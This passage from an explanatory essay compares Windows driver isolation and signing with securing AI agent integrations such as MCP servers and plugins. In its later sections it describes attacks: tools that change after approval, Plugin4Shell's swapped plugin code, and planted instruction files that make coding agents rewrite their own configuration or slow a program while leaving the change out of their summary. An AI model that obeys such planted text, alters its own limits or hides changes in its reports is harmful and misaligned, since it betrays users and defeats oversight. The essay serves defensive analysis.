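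The result is only as narrow as the service's scopes. A scope for sending mail usually covers every recipient, but a Progent rule can allow just one. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues aim for similar precision, so that a request to transfer $100 to Bob authorizes only that transfer. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that dividing a request into such permissions can be ambiguous, as it was with Alice's meeting.

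### From a unit converter to a shell

How well premise 4 holds depends on the integration:

| Integration | What someone can list in advance | What depends on the request |
|---|---|---|
| Unit converter | Everything: no files, no network, no accounts | Nothing |
| Weather forecast | One network address | The location |
| Calendar | The tools and the account | The dates, the attendees and the text |
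| Browser | Perhaps some forbidden websites | Nearly everything the agent does on a site |
| Shell | The files and addresses within reach | Every command |

The unit converter is simpler than any driver and has no permissions to misuse, though a malicious one can still return wrong numbers or hostile text. A currency converter needs one permission, to fetch exchange rates. For a calendar integration, a fixed list of permissions can rule out access to files and other accounts, but a rule applied to each request has to limit what the integration does within the calendar.

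Rules are harder to write for a browser because its tools are clicks and keystrokes. A rule that allows a click at a certain position means little, since the same click may open a page or confirm a payment. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system, ceLLMate, that instead applies rules to the web requests that clicks cause. A payment and a page view produce different requests, but the system needs information from each website's developers to know which is which.

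Rules about actions are almost useless when the agent has a shell, which runs any command the agent types. By June 2026, about half of the active command-line users of Claude Code had written a standing rule that allowed some shell commands. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python program. Anthropic's auto mode ignores such rules because a Python program can do nearly anything a shell can.

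Limiting what a shell can reach is more practical. In a container with a copy of one project and no network access, any command may run, because the most damage it can do is destroy the copy. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. For example, if a project has to download a library, the developer must allow network access to at least one address, and the next project may need a different one.

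## Integrations that avoid the boundary or change after approval

User mode restricts only the drivers that run in it. Someone who wants control of a Windows computer has little reason to write a UMDF driver if Windows will load their code into the kernel instead. Premise 5 (that the code cannot avoid the boundary) therefore depends, for drivers, on who may supply kernel code. For integrations, it also depends on whether the code has changed since the user approved it.

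### Driver signing

A digital signature lets Windows check who vouched for a driver and whether anyone has changed the file since. *Advancing Windows driver security* (Waxman, 2026) describes how a driver maker gets one through the Windows Hardware Compatibility Program (WHCP). Microsoft checks the maker's identity, scans the driver for malware and requires results from a set of compatibility tests. It then signs the driver with a key that only Microsoft holds.

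The older cross-signing program, from the early 2000s, was much less strict. Outside certificate authorities gave makers certificates for signing their own drivers. The authorities vetted makers to varying degrees, and the program gave no assurance that a driver was secure or compatible. Makers also had to guard their own signing keys, which led to theft and abuse. Microsoft ended the program in 2021, but Windows continued to trust many of the drivers signed under it.

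A driver with a valid signature can still have bugs. The FPS Review's *Microsoft’s April 2026 Windows Update Ends Trust for Cross-Signed Kernel Drivers* explains that attackers load old, legitimately signed drivers with known flaws to gain access to the kernel and disable security tools.

The April 2026 update introduced a stricter policy for Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025. By default, the kernel will load only drivers that have passed WHCP or are on a list of reputable older drivers. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy*, a Windows 11 computer starts blocking other drivers only after it has run for 100 hours and restarted three times without loading one. If it loads one, both counts return to zero, so a computer that regularly uses such a driver can remain unprotected indefinitely.

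The policy also doesn't block a vulnerable driver that has passed WHCP or is on the list. According to Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025), the company is adding many new certification tests but will continue to support third-party kernel drivers. Security companies such as CrowdStrike can also keep their kernel code. Attackers therefore still have some ways into the kernel, though fewer than before.

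### Vetting in the MCP registries

For integrations, the closest equivalent is the registry that Windows keeps for agent connectors. Under its default policy, the registry lists an integration only if it is suitably packaged and signed, declares the capabilities it needs and can run contained. But users can get integrations elsewhere, as the victims of the fake points checkers did.

Public MCP registries demand far less. In The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), a researcher at OX Security describes the company's study of 15,465 servers listed in five registries. After removing duplicates, OX had 5,095 hostnames, the names by which computers find a server on the internet. It then checked where they led:

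| Finding | Share of hostnames | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted outside the United States | 15.6% | 795 |
| No longer led to a server address | 2.3% | 117 |
| Reached through a consumer tunneling service, so probably on someone's own machine | 0.45% | 23 |

Hosting outside the United States may break a company's rules about where its data can go, but it is not a fault in itself. The six hostnames on expired domains are more worrying, because anyone could register those domains for $4 to $12 a year. If Alice's weather company closed and a stranger bought its domain, her host application would send the stranger every forecast request and give the model whatever text came back, even though nothing on her computer had changed.

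OX also reports finding "no guardrails and no review" in the marketplaces. The article does not explain how OX tested this, and OX benefits from the conclusion because it sells security products. However, the academic paper *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) also found that MCP registries let anyone publish and lack effective security checks. In one registry, mcp.so, 6.75 percent of the links to server files did not work.

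The difference from Windows depends partly on who publishes integrations, not just on how many there are. Microsoft counts tens of thousands of active driver families from thousands of partners, and *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry. But a driver's maker usually sells hardware and can pay for certification. Someone who publishes a free integration in an evening probably won't, so equally strict rules would remove many honest integrations along with the malicious ones.

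A server's popularity is a poor substitute for vetting. Kraishan scanned the source code of 14,353 servers, corrected for the scanner's false alarms, and estimated that about 7.6 percent had a serious weakness. Servers with more GitHub stars had only slightly lower odds of having one.

### Approval that goes stale

An integration can change after it has been vetted and the user has approved it. *ETDI* (2025) gives the example of a tool called Daily Wallpaper. The user approves it, and its author later changes it so that it also searches the user's documents for financial terms and uploads the matches. The name and version number stay the same, so the host application doesn't prompt the user to approve it again. Security researchers call this a rug pull.

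Harmless changes of this kind are common, which makes harmful ones harder to notice. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the registry. In 40.6 percent of them, the description or destination had changed while the identifiers stayed the same. Most of these changes may be harmless, such as an author rewriting a description. But 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same registry name, and MCP does not notify existing users of such a move.

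The registry also keeps no record of tool definitions, so comparing registry entries will not show whether an author has added hidden instructions to a tool's description. As of March 2026, MCP host applications did not alert users when a definition changed, according to *MCP-38* (2026).

A host application can detect some changes by storing a fingerprint (a short value calculated from a text or file, which changes if anyone alters the original). *ETDI* proposes going further, with signed and versioned tool definitions. Each check covers only part of an integration:

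| What may change | Possible check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description | Compare its fingerprint with the approved one | New code behind the same description |
| Local program | Compare the fingerprint of its files | Harmful code that was there from the start |
| Remote integration's address | Compare it with the approved address | A new owner of the same address |
| Remote program | Repeat test calls and compare the answers | A program that behaves well only during tests |

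The author of postmark-mcp could add the hidden recipient without changing the tool's description, so only the second check would have caught the change. Users can also pin a local integration by setting the host application to use one exact version. Pinning blocks malicious updates, but it also blocks security fixes until the user approves a newer version.

A remote program is harder to check because the user never receives its files. Its author may publish clean source code and run something else. *ProbeID* (2026) tested calling tools repeatedly as a partial remedy. Over 77 days, the answers from seven tools on 16 servers drifted, although no server's version number changed. In a separate experiment with simulated rug pulls, checking tools at the time of use cut the share of corrupted calls from 6.3 to 1.7 percent.

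A tool's answers can change even when its program has not. The researchers left one tool out of their count because something in its environment had changed its answers. A check that treated every new answer as a rug pull would soon block Alice's weather integration, because its answers change with the weather.

A driver's behavior can also change after approval. CrowdStrike caused its 2024 outage by sending new data to a driver that customers already had, and a signature on the driver's file does not cover data that arrives later.

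### Plugin4Shell

Pinning works only if the host application checks that it received the pinned version. On September 17, 2026, the security company AIR reported that four coding agents had failed to check this. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes how someone who controlled a plugin's repository could, without any click from the user, make an agent install different code while it still showed the version that reviewers had approved.

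The attacker needed control of the repository, but could gain it through a stolen account or a change of ownership, even if the original author was honest. The marketplace could not fully solve the problem because the agent itself fetched the code.

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on September 27:

| Agent | Vendor | Response |
|---|---|---|
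| Claude Code | Anthropic | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on June 16 |
| Codex | OpenAI | Fixed in version 0.146.0, which AIR verified on August 12 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | Google | No fix planned, because Google is retiring the product |

Digital Matters found no security advisory from any of the four vendors. The release notes for the corrected version of Claude Code did not mention the fix, so a user who relied on them would have had no reason to update quickly.

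AIR sells a competing marketplace for plugins, but the two fixes support its account of the flaw. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the remedy as one line of code that compares the installed version with the pinned one and stops if they differ. Windows similarly checks the signature of a driver before loading it.

A sandbox around the plugin would have limited the damage even without the fix, but plugins in these agents run with the user's permissions by default.

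### An agent that edits its own configuration

An attacker who can get the agent to add a new integration does not have to change an approved one. Coding agents read instruction files from the folder where they start. Programmers use these files to explain a project's rules, and the agents are designed to follow them.

In October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported a malicious instruction file in a customer's Downloads folder. According to its *Markdown Is the New Executable*, the file led a coding agent to rewrite its own configuration and try to install a known malicious package. Forever Security's software blocked the installation, and the company then reproduced the attack on Codex and Claude Code. A coding agent's configuration typically also lists its integrations, so an agent that can edit the configuration can add an integration without asking the user.

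Nobody knows how the file reached the customer's computer. Forever Security showed that a website could have put it there without the user clicking anything, but did not show that this happened. The company also reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) points out that Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents and that nobody has independently checked its figures.

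An integration or other installed code could also plant such a file. *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, by NVIDIA's security testers, describes a compromised software library that wrote an instruction file for Codex. The file contained instructions to slow down the user's program and leave the change out of the agent's summary. The library influenced the agent's actions this way without supplying a tool.

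An agent can read instructions without permission to change its own limits. Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because the agents followed instruction files as intended, but this applies only to reading the files. The host application could keep the configuration under a different account, or make it read-only inside the agent's container. It could then add an integration only after the user confirmed it in a window that the model cannot operate.

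Software confined by a boundary must not be able to change that boundary. Windows applies this rule to its driver policy by requiring a person to restart the computer and change a firmware setting to turn the policy off. Microsoft designed these steps to prevent malicious software with administrator rights from doing so. An agent that runs under Alice's account and keeps its settings in a file she can edit has no comparable protection.

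### Signed admission of tool servers

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes a signature check for integrations, built into an agent called Enclawed. An integration publishes a short document with its identity, publisher, version and clearance, which is the most sensitive class of data it may handle. The document can also list the internet hosts from which the integration may run. Someone the organization trusts signs the document beforehand, with a key that never has to be on the integration's server.

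Suppose a hospital wants its agent to use a scheduling integration that handles patient data:

1. The agent's host application downloads the document and looks up the signer in its own list of trusted keys. It locks this list at startup, so a misled model cannot add a signer later.
2. It checks that the key is still valid, that this signer may approve integrations for patient data, and that nobody has altered the document.
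3. It checks that the clearance is high enough and that the integration is running from a permitted host.
4. At each call, it checks the clearance again and looks for the tool on a list that the hospital has approved for this integration. If the tool is missing, the host application refuses the call before sending anything.

The host application records approvals and refusals in a log that reveals later tampering. In the stricter edition of Enclawed, a failed check blocks the connection. The open edition only warns, and the host application may proceed.

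Metere, whose company makes Enclawed, had a language model generate 27,025 different disguised tool names and 14,378 forged documents. Enclawed rejected all of them. This result is reassuring about the program but is weak evidence about attacks in general, because a disguised name never exactly matches an approved one and the model did not have a signing key.

The signature covers the document, not the integration's code. An approved scheduling integration could still send copies of appointments to its author, and Metere explicitly leaves misuse of permitted tools to other defenses. The check also does not detect a tool that keeps its name but changes after admission, so Metere recommends a separate monitor for such changes.

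The documents have no expiry date either, though the signing keys can. If the scheduling company let its domain lapse, a new owner could publish the old document at the same address and pass every check until the key expired or the hospital removed it.

Few integrations can use the full process so far because public ones do not publish these documents. For Gmail, Enclawed relies on a locally signed file instead. If the list of approved tools includes searching mail and writing drafts but not deleting messages, a prompt injection still cannot make the agent call the deletion tool.

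### What vetting and isolation each contribute

Vetting reduces the chance that a bad integration reaches the user, and isolation reduces the damage it can do afterwards. If q is the probability that an installed integration is malicious and D(P) is the worst damage its permissions allow, the expected damage is at most

q × D(P).

If vetting keeps out nine of every ten malicious integrations and a sandbox cuts the worst damage by 90 percent, together they reduce this limit by 99 percent. The fake points checkers come close to this favorable case because their job required almost no access. A sandbox may barely reduce the damage a malicious mail integration can do to the user's mail, so the combined reduction there would stay near the 90 percent from vetting alone.

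Certification tests find some accidental bugs before release, but identity checks do not, since an honest company can ship a serious bug under its own name. Isolation limits the harm from the bugs that remain, even if nobody knows they exist.

Windows vets drivers most strictly where isolation is weakest, and the 2026 policy applies only to kernel drivers. A company could treat integrations the same way. A unit converter that runs in a container without network access and returns only numbers needs little review. An integration that can send email to anyone should come from a known publisher and be pinned to one version, and someone should reread its code before each update.
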